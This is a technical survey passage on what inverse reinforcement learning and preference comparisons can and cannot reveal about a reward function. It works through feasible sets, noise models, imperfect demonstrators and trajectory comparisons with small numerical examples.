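A policy's expected return is the best possible one minus the shortfalls it incurs. Let x be the shortfall of action 0 in state 0 and y its shortfall in state 1. "Stay" loses x, "swap" loses y, and "always 0" loses 1½x + ½y. The original reward has x = y = 1, and the new one has x = 1 and y = 4. "Always 0" is better than "swap" when y exceeds 3x, which is true only of the new reward. It is never better than "stay", so all rewards that make "always 1" optimal rank "stay" at least as high as "always 0".

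Among the transformations that keep the policy order, shaping and redistribution leave every shortfall unchanged, and scaling multiplies them all by the same factor. But an optimality-preserving transformation can change each positive shortfall to any other positive number. With 10 states, 4 actions and a single best action in each state, there are 30 positive shortfalls. The policy order determines the 29 independent ratios between them, which the optimal policy leaves entirely open.

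### How much of the order an optimal policy leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except those with only one state and two actions, some rewards share all their optimal policies but not their policy order. Those environments have only one shortfall, so rewards cannot differ in the ratio between shortfalls, and a policy ranks higher the more often it takes the better action. With a third action, two rewards can agree on the best action but disagree about which of the other two has the larger shortfall, and so rank policies differently.

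Two rewards that both make a the only best outcome can have a STARC distance arbitrarily close to 0.87, where 1 means that their orders are exactly reversed. For example, suppose that the true reward is (4, 3.99, 0) and a program learns (4, 0, 3.99). If the program fails to reach a and chooses c over b, it gets a true reward of 0 instead of 3.99. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning algorithms often are not guaranteed to find a global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the entire policy order.

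The result assumes that rewards can be any function of the state, the action and the next state, and it can fail for a narrower class. In the two-state world, suppose that the reward depends only on the current state. If "always 1" is the only optimal policy, then R(1) > R(0). All rewards that satisfy this differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so they rank policies in the same order, and the optimal policy determines that order. With three states and a reward for each, the optimal policy usually leaves the ratio of the differences between rewards undetermined.

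### Three descriptions of the same feasible set

There are three common ways to write down the feasible set when the observer knows the environment and an optimal agent's policy. They are easiest to compare for a deterministic policy π that visits every state.

The first is the matrix inequality from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives it from Bellman optimality. Write V for (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, the value of following π. The policy is optimal if no other action does better for one step before the agent returns to π:

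R + γP_πV ≥ R + γP_aV.

The reward depends only on the state, so both sides contain the same R. Cancelling R and substituting for V gives the matrix inequality. If the reward depends on the action, R no longer cancels, and the condition becomes V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γE[V(S′)] for every state and action.

The linear-programming form keeps this Bellman inequality but treats the values as unknowns, so that nobody has to invert a matrix. A reward R is feasible if there is some function v such that

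v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γE[v(S′)] for all s and a, and E[v(S₀)] = η · R.

The inequalities make v an upper bound on what any policy can achieve, and the equation requires the observed policy to reach that bound. By the formula for J, the equation holds only if Σ η(s, a)δ(s, a) = 0, where δ is now the shortfall measured against v. No term in this sum is negative, so every action the agent takes has shortfall zero. This matches the condition for an optimality-preserving transformation, with v as ψ, except that actions the agent never takes may also have shortfall zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses this form because R and v both enter linearly, so a standard solver can search over them together (50 unknowns for 10 states and 4 actions). The form also covers imperfect demonstrators if the equation is replaced with a bound on how far the agent falls short.

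The third form is geometric and treats the set of occupancy measures as a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. R is feasible for an agent with occupancy measure η if

η · R ≥ η′ · R for every occupancy measure η′.

The vectors R that satisfy this make up the normal cone of the polytope at η. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what it contains. Every reward in the cone is the zero reward plus some potential shaping, minus a penalty of any size on each state-action pair that the agent never takes. We can read this off the definition of the shortfall by rearranging it:

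R(s, a) = (v(s) − γE[v(S′)]) − δ(s, a).

The bracket is potential shaping, averaged over next states, with potential −v, where v is the value function of the linear program. The penalty δ is the slack in the program's inequalities.

In the three-outcome case, when the person always takes a, the cone consists of the rewards v(1, 1, 1) − x(0, 1, 0) − y(0, 0, 1) with x and y at least zero. The reward (4, 3, 0), for example, has v = 4, x = 1 and y = 4. If the person mixes a and b, their lottery lies on an edge of the triangle, so r_a must equal r_b and only c can have a penalty. If they mix all three, they must be indifferent between them, and the cone shrinks to the multiples of (1, 1, 1).

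The two-state world shows that the forms agree. Suppose the agent always takes action 1. Its values are V(1) = 2R(1, 1) and V(0) = R(0, 1) + R(1, 1), and the Bellman inequalities for action 0 become

½R(0, 1) + ½R(1, 1) ≥ R(0, 0) and 1½R(1, 1) − ½R(0, 1) ≥ R(1, 0).

The normal cone gives the same two inequalities, which require "always 1" to do at least as well as "stay", with return R(0, 0) + R(1, 1), and "swap", with return R(0, 1) + R(1, 0). The comparison with "always 0" is redundant because it is 1½ times the inequality for "stay" plus ½ times the one for "swap". If the reward depends only on the state, both inequalities reduce to R(1) ≥ R(0), as does the matrix inequality.

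In general, an observer needs to compare the agent's policy only with policies that differ from it in a single state. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means 30 comparisons instead of one for each of the 1,048,576 deterministic policies.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also cover agents that must obey a limit, such as a cap on how often they may do something risky. A binding limit adds its own direction to the cone. Suppose a person choosing between a and b may take b at most three quarters of the time, and takes it exactly that often. An observer who doesn't know about the cap concludes from this mixture that r_a = r_b, while one who knows about it can conclude only that r_b ≥ r_a.

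### States the agent never visits

The three forms are equivalent only if the agent visits every state. The matrix inequality compares actions in all states, so the observer has to know what the agent would do in each of them. The other two forms use the occupancy measure, which is zero in states the agent never enters, so they do not constrain its behaviour there.

Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in unvisited states still cannot be chosen arbitrarily. Suppose the agent in the two-state world always starts in state 1 and stays there, collecting 1 per step, for an expected return of 2. The observer never sees it in state 0, so R(0, 0) could be 100, which would make staying in state 0 worth 200. For the agent to be optimal, the move from state 1 to state 0 must then have a reward of at most −98, because −98 + ½ · 200 = 2. In general, the rewards for leaving the visited states must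 be low enough that leaving is no better than the observed behaviour.

The same behaviour also fits a reward with nothing of value in state 0. If the agent started there, it would stay under one reward and leave at once under the other.

### Optimal actions the agent never shows

A person with the reward (4, 4, 0) may always take action a out of habit. The observer can rule this out only under the stricter model, in which people take every optimal action with positive probability. Otherwise the feasible set has to include rewards under which a ties with another action.

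As a result, even unlimited demonstrations of an optimal policy may not be enough for a program to learn an optimal policy. Suppose the true reward is (4, 3, 0), the person always takes a, and a program that allows for hidden ties infers (4, 4, 0). The inferred reward fits the data perfectly, but a program that optimises it may take b, which has a lower true reward than a.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, met this problem when designing a short test of whether a robot shares a human's values. They count a robot as aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's. Checking that the human's policy is optimal under the robot's reward is not enough, because a robot whose reward is zero everywhere would pass and could then do anything. A robot whose reward ties the human's policy with a worse one would also pass.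 They therefore make the inequalities strict. For a human with the reward (4, 3, 0), the robot's reward must have r_a > r_b and r_a > r_c. They can do this because the human in this version of the test knows their own reward, and so knows which of the actions they never take are worse. An observer who has only the human's behaviour does not know this.

### Degenerate rewards

The zero reward is not the only one that fits every demonstrator. Any reward with no shortfalls does so too, and up to redistribution these rewards are the zero reward plus potential shaping. Some of them look as if they describe an agent with definite tastes. In the two-state world, the reward

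R(0, 0) = 0, R(0, 1) = 2, R(1, 0) = −4, R(1, 1) = −2

seems to describe an agent that likes entering state 1 and dislikes leaving it. But it comes from shaping the zero reward with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 4, and every policy has an expected return of −2. An engineer who filters out constant rewards would miss it. To catch it, they could compute the shortfalls and check whether all of them are zero.

Normalising the rewards doesn't remove the problem either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires all rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which excludes the zero reward but not a constant reward. For a person who always takes a, the feasible set is a quadrilateral with corners at (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). At every corner except (1, 0, 0), another outcome is as good as a.

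A feasible reward picked at random would almost never have one of these ties, because they occur only on the boundary of the feasible set. But linear-programming solvers commonly return corners of the set, and which corner depends on the objective and on how the solver chooses among equally good solutions. A program that only requires the reward to be feasible may well return a useless one.

### Rules that pick one reward

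Researchers usually respond to this ambiguity by adding assumptions until a single reward is left. Skalse and colleagues instead describe everything consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, a practice from econometrics that they trace to Charles Manski and Elie Tamer.

A rule for picking one reward cannot replace the missing evidence. Suppose one person has the reward (4, 3, 0) over a, b and c, and another has (4, 0, 3). Both always take a, so any rule that works only from their choices must assign them the same reward. If that reward puts b above c, it is wrong about the second person, and if it puts c above b, it is wrong about the first. If it ties b and c, it is wrong about both.

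Ng and Russell's margin heuristic ends in such a tie, because it returns (1, 0, 0) for both people when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proposes two rules that show the difference between assumption and evidence. One picks the feasible reward with the largest gap in return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy that the user knows or assumes to be much worse. If the baseline always takes c and the user knows that c is worse than a, that knowledge is evidence, because it rules out every reward that ties a and c. But with rewards that add up to 1, the rule again returns (1, 0, 0), which gives b the same reward as c although the user knows nothing about b.

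The other rule requires a positive shortfall for every action that no demonstrator took. This excludes the constant reward and the hidden ties, and it is correct if the demonstrators together took every optimal action. It is wrong about a person who likes a and b equally but happens to take only a.

Maximum-entropy methods make an extra assumption that is harder to recognise because it is part of the behavioural model. They assume that the agent values randomness as well as reward, so the probability of each action depends on how good it is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this assumption makes the methods precise. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 2. If its objective includes the entropy of its choices, it takes the better action 88% of the time, and an observer who knows this objective can infer the difference of 2 from that frequency. If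 a quadratic penalty replaces the entropy, the agent always takes the better action. The other action's reward could then be much lower without changing the agent's behaviour, so the observer is again left with a wide range of possible rewards.

Assuming maximum entropy can also lead an observer to infer preferences that the person doesn't have. Suppose that somebody likes a and b equally, takes a three times out of four because it is closer to hand, and never takes c. An observer who assumes optimal choice concludes that r_a = r_b ≥ r_c, which is correct. An observer who assumes maximum entropy, with the usual weight of 1 on randomness, concludes that r_a exceeds r_b by ln 3, or about 1.1, and that no finite reward for c fits exactly. The frequencies are evidence of how strongly the person prefers a to b only if people choose as the model assumes.

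## What noisy or imperfect demonstrators reveal

If a person sometimes chooses a worse outcome, an observer can work out how much worse it is from how often they choose it, provided the observer knows how the chance of a worse choice depends on the size of the difference. The observer can't do this if the person always chooses the best outcome.

Suppose somebody takes a 60% of the time, b 30% and c 10%. The usual model of a noisy chooser makes the probability of each outcome proportional to exp(βr), where r is its reward and β, the inverse temperature, measures how precise the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach a perfect optimiser. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

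ln(p_a / p_b) = β(r_a − r_b).

With β = 1, the gap between a and b is ln 2, about 0.69, and the gap between b and c is ln 3, about 1.10. The rewards are therefore (1.79, 1.10, 0) plus any constant. Outcome b lies ln 3/ln 6, or 61%, of the way from c to a, which determines the ranking of all lotteries. For example, b is better than a coin flip between a and c. An observer who doesn't know β learns only the product βr, so the scale of the rewards stays unknown, but the 61% is the same for any β.

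### Noisy agents in an MDP

Two versions of this model are common when choices have later consequences. A Boltzmann-rational agent judges each action as if it would act optimally from then on, so its probabilities depend on the shortfalls δ(s, a), the amounts by which actions miss the best value:

π(a | s) is proportional to exp(−βδ(s, a)).

The best action has zero shortfall and the highest probability. Dividing its probability by another action's and taking the logarithm gives βδ, where δ is the other action's shortfall. A Boltzmann-rational policy therefore determines the size of every shortfall, but an optimal policy does not.

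The two rewards from the two-state world both make "always 1" optimal, but they lead a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 to behave differently. If action 0 has a shortfall of 1 in both states, the agent chooses action 1 in each state 73% of the time. If the shortfall is instead 4 in state 1, the agent chooses action 1 there 98% of the time, so an observer can tell the rewards apart.

A maximum-causal-entropy agent differs in that it takes its own future randomness into account and values it. Its soft values satisfy

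Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(S′)] and V(s) = (1/β) ln Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a)),

and it takes action a with probability exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). With shortfalls of 1 and 4, this agent takes action 1 in state 0 only 70% of the time. Action 0 would keep it in state 0, where the choice is closer and so offers more valuable randomness.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. For the Boltzmann-rational agent, the proof uses the action log-probabilities to recover how far each action's value falls below that of the best action in the same state. Rewards with the same shortfalls differ only by shaping and redistribution. Neither changes how policies rank in that environment, so the observer knows the ranking of all policies there.

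With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy has 30 free probabilities, which matches the 30 free numbers in the reward once shaping and redistribution are factored out. If β is unknown, the only other thing the observer cannot recover is the reward's scale, which does not affect how the reward ranks policies.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had an earlier form of the result, for maximum-causal-entropy agents whose reward depends only on the state and the action. They take a policy π that gives every action positive probability and let v be any function of the state. Then exactly one reward makes π the agent's policy and v its value function:

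R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)].

The policy does not determine v, so the observer can choose one number freely for each state. Suppose the agent in the two-state world takes action 1 with probability 0.73 everywhere. With v = 0, the formula gives rewards of −0.31 for action 1 and −1.31 for action 0. With v = 2.63 in both states, it gives 1 and 0. Cao and colleagues point out that several well-known algorithms in effect assume a constant v, which treats the demonstrator as caring only about immediate reward. That assumption is consistent with the behaviour, but so is every other choice of v. Skalse and Abate note that rewards that also depend on the next state have further structure, which is where redistribution applies. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability result to infinite sets of states and actions, where the reward is also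 unconstrained on anything the agent does with probability zero.

Noise also helps with unvisited states, because a noisy agent takes every action some of the time and so, over many runs, enters every state that any policy can reach. Skalse and colleagues show that an observer who sees just its trajectories misses only the rewards of unreachable transitions, which affect no policy's return.

These results assume unlimited data, and the amount needed can be impossibly large. With rewards (40, 30, 0) and β = 1, a person chooses b about once in 22,000 choices and c about once in 2 × 10¹⁷. Nobody will ever see them choose c, so in practice the observer cannot tell how far its reward lies below b's. Their behaviour is almost as uninformative as an optimal agent's.

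### The parallel in econometrics

Economists use the same formulas but derive them from a different account of behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Dynamic discrete choice is the branch of econometrics that infers people's preferences from sequences of choices. It grew out of Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of single choices, which John Rust extended to sequences in 1987.

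In Rust's model, each action carries a random bonus on top of its reward R(s, a). The person sees the bonuses and always takes the action with the highest total value. The observer doesn't see the bonuses, so the choices look random. If the bonuses follow an extreme-value distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the maximum-causal-entropy model. The values also satisfy the same soft Bellman equation, with the spread of the bonuses corresponding to 1/β.

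Economists and machine-learning researchers need the rewards for different purposes. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied little, so past data were a poor guide to the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what car owners value and computed how they would respond. Machine-learning researchers more often want a reward to train a program. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google researchers learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Both fields face the same identification problem. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls identification the defining challenge for econometricians.

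Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anybody should care about the entropy of their own policy, and how we explain noisy choices has practical consequences. For example, an adviser might offer to always provide option *a* to a person who chooses *a*, *b* and *c* with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

- If their choices of b and c are slips, their average reward is 0.6 × 1.79 + 0.3 × 1.10 = 1.40. Always getting a would raise it to 1.79.
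- If they respond to hidden bonuses, their average reward including bonuses is ln 10, or 2.30. Always getting a would lower it to 1.79, because the bonuses on a average zero.

An observer sees the same choice frequencies and infers the same rewards whether a person sometimes departs from action a by mistake or for hidden reasons. The recovered ranking puts "always a" above the person's own behaviour, which is good advice only if the departures are mistakes. If the person has hidden reasons, the ranking covers only policies that ignore them.

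### Where the extra information comes from

The theorem of Cao and colleagues applies to any policy π that gives every action positive probability. Every such policy fits the maximum-causal-entropy model under some reward, so no amount of data from one environment can show that the model is wrong. An observer who concludes that b lies 61% of the way from c to a is therefore relying on an untested formula as well as the frequencies.

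The answer depends on the formula assumed for the person's choices. Suppose the person maximises expected reward minus a quadratic penalty, ½(p_a² + p_b² + p_c²), instead of expected reward plus entropy. The penalty also favours spreading choices out. When all three probabilities are positive, the gaps between rewards equal the gaps between probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2. Outcome b's reward is then only 40% of the way from c's to a's, so the coin flip between a and c is better than b.

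| What the observer assumes about the person | Rewards that fit frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | b against a coin flip between a and c |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best outcome | All three equal | Equally good |
| Maximises reward plus entropy | (1.79, 1.10, 0) plus a constant | b is better |
| Maximises reward minus the quadratic penalty | (0.5, 0.2, 0) plus a constant | The coin flip is better |
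| Takes better outcomes more often | Every r with r_a > r_b > r_c | Unknown |

The last row keeps only the plausible part of the noise model, without the formula. The observer then learns the ranking of the three outcomes, which is more than an optimal chooser reveals, but not how far apart their rewards are. A different menu could distinguish the two precise models. If only b and c are on offer, the entropy model predicts that the demonstrator picks b 75% of the time, while the quadratic model predicts 60%.

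The claim that an unknown noise level leaves only the scale undetermined also assumes that the level is the same in every state. Consider the agent that takes action 1 with probability 0.73 in state 0 and 0.98 in state 1. If precision β is equal in both states, the shortfall of action 0 is four times as large in state 1 as in state 0, and "always 0" is better than "swap". But the agent may pay more attention in state 1. With β = 1 in state 0 and β = 4 in state 1, the shortfalls are equal and "swap" is better than "always 0". If precision can vary freely between states, the observer can learn the ratios of shortfalls within each state but not between states.

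### Imperfect experts alongside an optimal one

An observer can also assume only a limit on how much reward the person loses by acting imperfectly, without a formula for the noise. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study this for an observer who watches one optimal agent and several weaker ones. Their example is a racing team that has data from professional drivers, test drivers and beginners, and wants to know what the professionals are trying to achieve.

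Suppose an optimal person always takes a, and another person always takes b and loses at most 0.2 by it. Then r_a − r_b is between 0 and 0.2. The upper limit comes from the imperfect person, because the optimal person's choices show only that a is at least as good as b. Outcome c could still be as good as a or far worse than b.

In an MDP, Poiani and colleagues describe the feasible set as the rewards that fit the optimal agent, with one more restriction for each imperfect expert. An action's shortfall is how much less value it gives than the best action. From every starting state, the expected discounted sum of the shortfalls along the expert's path must be at most a known number ξ. This limits only the shortfalls of actions that the expert takes and the optimal agent does not, so an expert who copies the optimal agent rules out no further rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an expert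 with ξ ≥ 1/(1 − γ) also rules out none, because no policy can lose more than that. The most useful expert behaves very differently from the optimal agent but does almost as well.

The restriction is weaker for actions the expert rarely takes. If the second person takes b only one time in ten and a otherwise, a total loss of at most 0.2 allows r_a − r_b to be as large as 2. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set is never easier than estimating the set for the optimal agent alone, and that in some cases the number of samples must grow as the experts' actions become rarer. When the experts are close enough to optimal, a simple algorithm that samples every state and action equally often matches the paper's lower bound on the number of samples.

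### Demonstrators who are all imperfect

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the optimal agent with a set of demonstrators. Each demonstrator k has an occupancy measure and a declared bound εₖ on how far their return falls below the best. The feasible set contains every reward under which all these bounds hold. As before, rewards are non-negative and sum to 1. Occupancy measures also sum to 1, so no policy's return can fall more than 1 below the best.

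One demonstrator may reveal very little. If the person with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the reward (1, 0, 0), they lose 0.4, so a valid bound on their loss must be at least 0.4. But the rewards (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) also satisfy this bound, with losses of 0.31 and 0.09. Each of the three rewards makes a different outcome best, so the observer can't tell which one is.

Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set of consistent rewards or leaves it unchanged. The set shrinks exactly when the newcomer would lose more than their declared bound under some reward in it. The paper also gives a simpler sufficient test. Let n be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the share of the newcomer's time spent outside them. A reward of 1/n on every visited pair is in the set because it makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal. The newcomer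 would lose α/n under this reward, so any bound below α/n excludes it. For example, if the earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the newcomer spends half their time elsewhere, a bound below 0.01 is enough to shrink the set. A newcomer who visits no new pairs can still shrink the set by taking the right actions more often.

If the declared bounds don't exclude the true reward, two theorems limit how wrong the remaining rewards can be. Both measure the error as the largest loss that any feasible reward assigns to the truly optimal policy, which nobody has observed.

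The first theorem covers nearly optimal demonstrators. If some demonstrator, or some weighted average of them, has an occupancy measure within total distance D of the optimal one and a suboptimality bound of ε, the error is at most D + ε. No reward exceeds 1, so moving from the demonstrator's behaviour to the optimal policy changes the return by at most D. With D = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the optimal policy loses at most 0.15 under any feasible reward.

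The other theorem applies even when all demonstrators are poor. Suppose the optimal policy loses more than some tolerance t under a wrong reward. That reward is excluded if some demonstrator k trails the optimal policy under it by at least εₖ − t, where εₖ is the bound on that demonstrator's loss. The demonstrator's total loss then exceeds (εₖ − t) + t = εₖ, which breaks the bound. To guarantee this gap, the theorem uses a reference reward under which the optimal policy is optimal and the demonstrator trails it by εₖ − t. The demonstrator must then trail by even more under the wrong reward. If such a demonstrator exists for every wrong reward, the error is at most t, and finitely many demonstrators can be enough.

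The paper calls this condition sufficient coverage, but it requires more than a group of demonstrators who between them take every right action. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be fine or wet, and a person can walk or take the bus. The true reward is ½ for walking in fine weather, ½ for taking the bus in wet weather and 0 otherwise. One demonstrator always walks and another always takes the bus. Together they take both right actions, and each loses ¼ on average. But each would also lose ¼ under the opposite reward, which favours the bus in fine weather and walking in wet weather. Both rewards are therefore feasible, and a program that optimises the wrong one makes the wrong choice every day.

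### Experiments with imperfect demonstrators

The grid-world experiment uses demonstrators who share more knowledge than these two. The world is a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 shortcut portals. Every demonstrator knows how to walk to the goal, but they know different portals. The researchers generated 100 runs per demonstrator on each of 20 random maps and chose the feasible reward with the largest gap over a baseline policy. They compared it with a maximum-entropy estimate fitted to the same runs.

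| Loss of the optimal policy under the learned reward | One demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last: feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last: maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal: feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single portal: maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

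In the first two rows, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and is therefore optimal. The last two rows are the harder test because no demonstrator knows more than one portal. The maximum-entropy estimate barely improves there, because it rates frequent behaviour as good and most demonstrators do the wrong thing at any given portal.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* also proves that this failure can be arbitrarily lopsided. Suppose demonstrators choose between a and b. One careful demonstrator, with a bound of 0.1, chooses a in 90% of cases, and many careless ones, with a bound of 1, always choose b. A bound of 1 excludes no rewards, so the careless demonstrators don't affect the feasible set, in which b's reward exceeds a's by at most 0.11. But a maximum-entropy estimate uses every choice, and with enough careless demonstrators the estimated reward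 for b is well above that for a. This happens even if the observer assigns them a low β, because at any positive β their constant choice of b counts as evidence that b is better.

The second experiment applies the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with arithmetic problems that take one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever another was needed. The researchers trained a scoring model on the demonstrators' answers and tested how often it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. The feasible-set method did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy estimate averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

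Part of that difference comes from extra information. The feasible-set method used a baseline answer in which every tool was the placeholder, and it learned to score the demonstrators above this baseline. The baseline in effect labelled the placeholder as bad. The maximum-entropy estimate used only the demonstrators' answers, in which placeholders were common. So the experiment shows that a known bad example is useful, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of replacing a noise model with bounds.

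The main practical difficulty is choosing the bounds, because an observer rarely knows how much a demonstrator loses. The paper suggests starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking the results on held-out data. Bounds that are too tight can go unnoticed, because a constant reward satisfies any bound and so the set of consistent rewards is never empty. If the observer sets a bound of 0.1 for the person with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the set excludes the true reward (1, 0, 0) and keeps rewards that make the outcomes nearly equal.

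If we know that one demonstrator does better than another by at least some margin, we can rule out constant rewards. These margins add up along a chain of demonstrators. If A does better than B by at least 0.2, and B does better than C by at least 0.1, then under every feasible reward the best policy scores at least 0.3 higher than the worst.

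## What comparisons of trajectories reveal

An observer can ask people to judge behaviour instead of watching what they do. In their 2023 paper on invariance partitions, Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward would go undetected under several kinds of judgement, assuming unlimited data. A judge may state the exact return of each trajectory, pick the better of two trajectories, with or without mistakes, or choose between gambles whose outcomes are trajectories.

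### Exact returns

Suppose a judge sees whole trajectories from the start and records the exact return of each. Potential shaping changes a trajectory's return by −Φ(s₀), so the recorded returns stay the same exactly when Φ is zero in every starting state. They also stay the same if the reward changes only on steps that no trajectory can contain. Skalse and colleagues prove that these two kinds of change, alone or combined, are the only ones that preserve every return.

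In the two-state world, the shaped reward with entries 0, 3, −4 and −1 comes from Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 4. If the agent always starts in state 0, this reward gives every trajectory the same return as the original. For example, moving to state 1 and staying there earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 under the original reward and 3 − ½ − ¼ − … = 2 under the shaped one. If the agent can also start in state 1, trajectories from that state have returns 4 lower under the shaped reward, so we can use the judge's numbers to tell the rewards apart.

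Two rewards that agree on the return of every trajectory can differ only by potential shaping. To see why, split a trajectory at some state s. The part before s contributes a fixed amount under each reward, so the difference between the two returns of the part after s must be the same however the trajectory continues. Call this difference Φ(s). The two rewards then differ on a step from s to s′ by exactly γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

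Exact returns reveal S′-redistribution because the judge scores a winning raffle ticket and a losing one separately. If the judge also scores trajectory fragments, the scores reveal shaping too, because a single step is a fragment and its return is its reward.

### Noisy comparisons of fragments

Most people can say which of two trajectories they prefer, even if they cannot put a meaningful number on either. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the log-odds of preferring one trajectory fragment to another are β times the difference between their returns, where β is the judge's precision.

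Skalse and colleagues show that if a judge follows this model and compares fragments of any length, an observer who knows β can determine the reward of every possible step, but not of impossible ones. The observer only has to ask the judge to compare each step with an empty fragment, which consists of one state and has a return of zero. The log-odds that the judge prefers the step are then βR(s, a, s′).

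This result depends on being able to compare fragments of different lengths. If all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward shifts all their returns equally, so every comparison stays the same. Suppose a robot in a maze receives −1 for each step until it reaches the exit. Adding 2 turns this into +1. Any two ten-step fragments that end before the exit tie under both rewards, but −1 per step makes the robot hurry to the exit and +1 per step makes it stay inside forever. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried to compensate for this by adding 50 artificial comparisons to each set of human ones. The learned rewards then led to near-optimal behaviour more often on every data set.

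Judges may compare fragments by regret instead of total reward, preferring the fragment whose actions fall less far short of the best available ones. A program that wrongly assumes these judges add up rewards learns −δ(s, a), the negative of each action's shortfall. This mistake is harmless in the environment where the program learned, because −δ is the true reward shaped with the optimal value function (and averaged over next states), so it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests that this may be why the usual method recovered good rewards from some of its human data.

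*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends the analysis to judges who have several objectives and can give any of four answers to a comparison. It describes the rewards that would produce the same answers, then examines which guarantees hold for all of them.

### Noisy comparisons of full trajectories

A judge who compares only full trajectories reveals slightly less about the reward function. The observer can work out how much better or worse each trajectory is than a reference, but not the return of the reference itself, so all returns are known only up to a common constant. Skalse and colleagues show that the observer therefore cannot detect potential shaping with the same value of Φ in every starting state, or changes to the reward for steps that the agent can never reach.

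In the three-outcome case, suppose people prefer a to b with odds of 2:1 and b to c with odds of 3:1. The noisy chooser with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same odds, so b's reward again lies 61% of the way from c's to a's, whatever β is.

Unlike choices from a single menu, comparisons can also show that the model is wrong. If people prefer a to b with odds of 2:1 and b to c with odds of 3:1, then under the model they should prefer a to c with odds of 6:1. If the odds are only 4:1, no reward function fits all three comparisons.

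This test doesn't work with a more flexible model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets the judge pay more attention to some pairs than others and lean towards one option by default. The log-odds for each pair are the difference in value, times an attention multiplier, plus a default. If the defaults are unrestricted, any values can fit any odds. For example, the values (0, 1, 4), which put c first and a last, fit the odds above if every multiplier is 1 and the defaults favour a over b by 1.69, b over c by 4.10 and a over c by 5.79.

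Without defaults, the observer can recover the ranking of the outcomes but not the gaps between them. The values (4, 3, 0) fit with multipliers of 0.69 for a against b, 0.37 for b against c and 0.45 for a against c. The values (4, 1, 0) fit just as well with multipliers of 0.23, 1.10 and 0.45, in the same order. The paper concludes that a larger network, a Bayesian prior or more data of the same kind cannot recover what people would prefer on reflection. The 61% therefore depends on assuming that people judge every pair with the same care.

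Judges may also differ in reliability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each judge a precision, which is negative for a judge who tends to pick the worse option. If the judges' comparisons overlap enough, the observer can recover all returns up to a constant and a common scale, but that scale can also be negative. If two judges always disagree, the data fit both a reward under which the first is reliable and the reversed reward, under which the second is. To tell which is right, the observer has to know the sign of at least one judge's precision.

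### Rankings without noise

Comparisons are less informative without noise, as are demonstrations. If the observer knows only that a is preferred to b and b to c, then b's return can lie anywhere between those of c and a.

For rankings of fragments, the undetected changes depend on the environment. Positive scaling never shows, and neither do changes to impossible steps. Apart from these, a change can go undetected only if it keeps the rewards of individual steps in the same order and keeps zero rewards at zero. Skalse and colleagues call such changes zero-preserving monotonic transformations, and give an example at each extreme:

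- An agent always earns a positive reward on leaving its first state and zero afterwards. Any other positive reward gives the same ranking.
- An agent stays in one state and has two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the better action once has the same return as taking the other twice. This tie fixes the ratio between the rewards, so only the scale is free.

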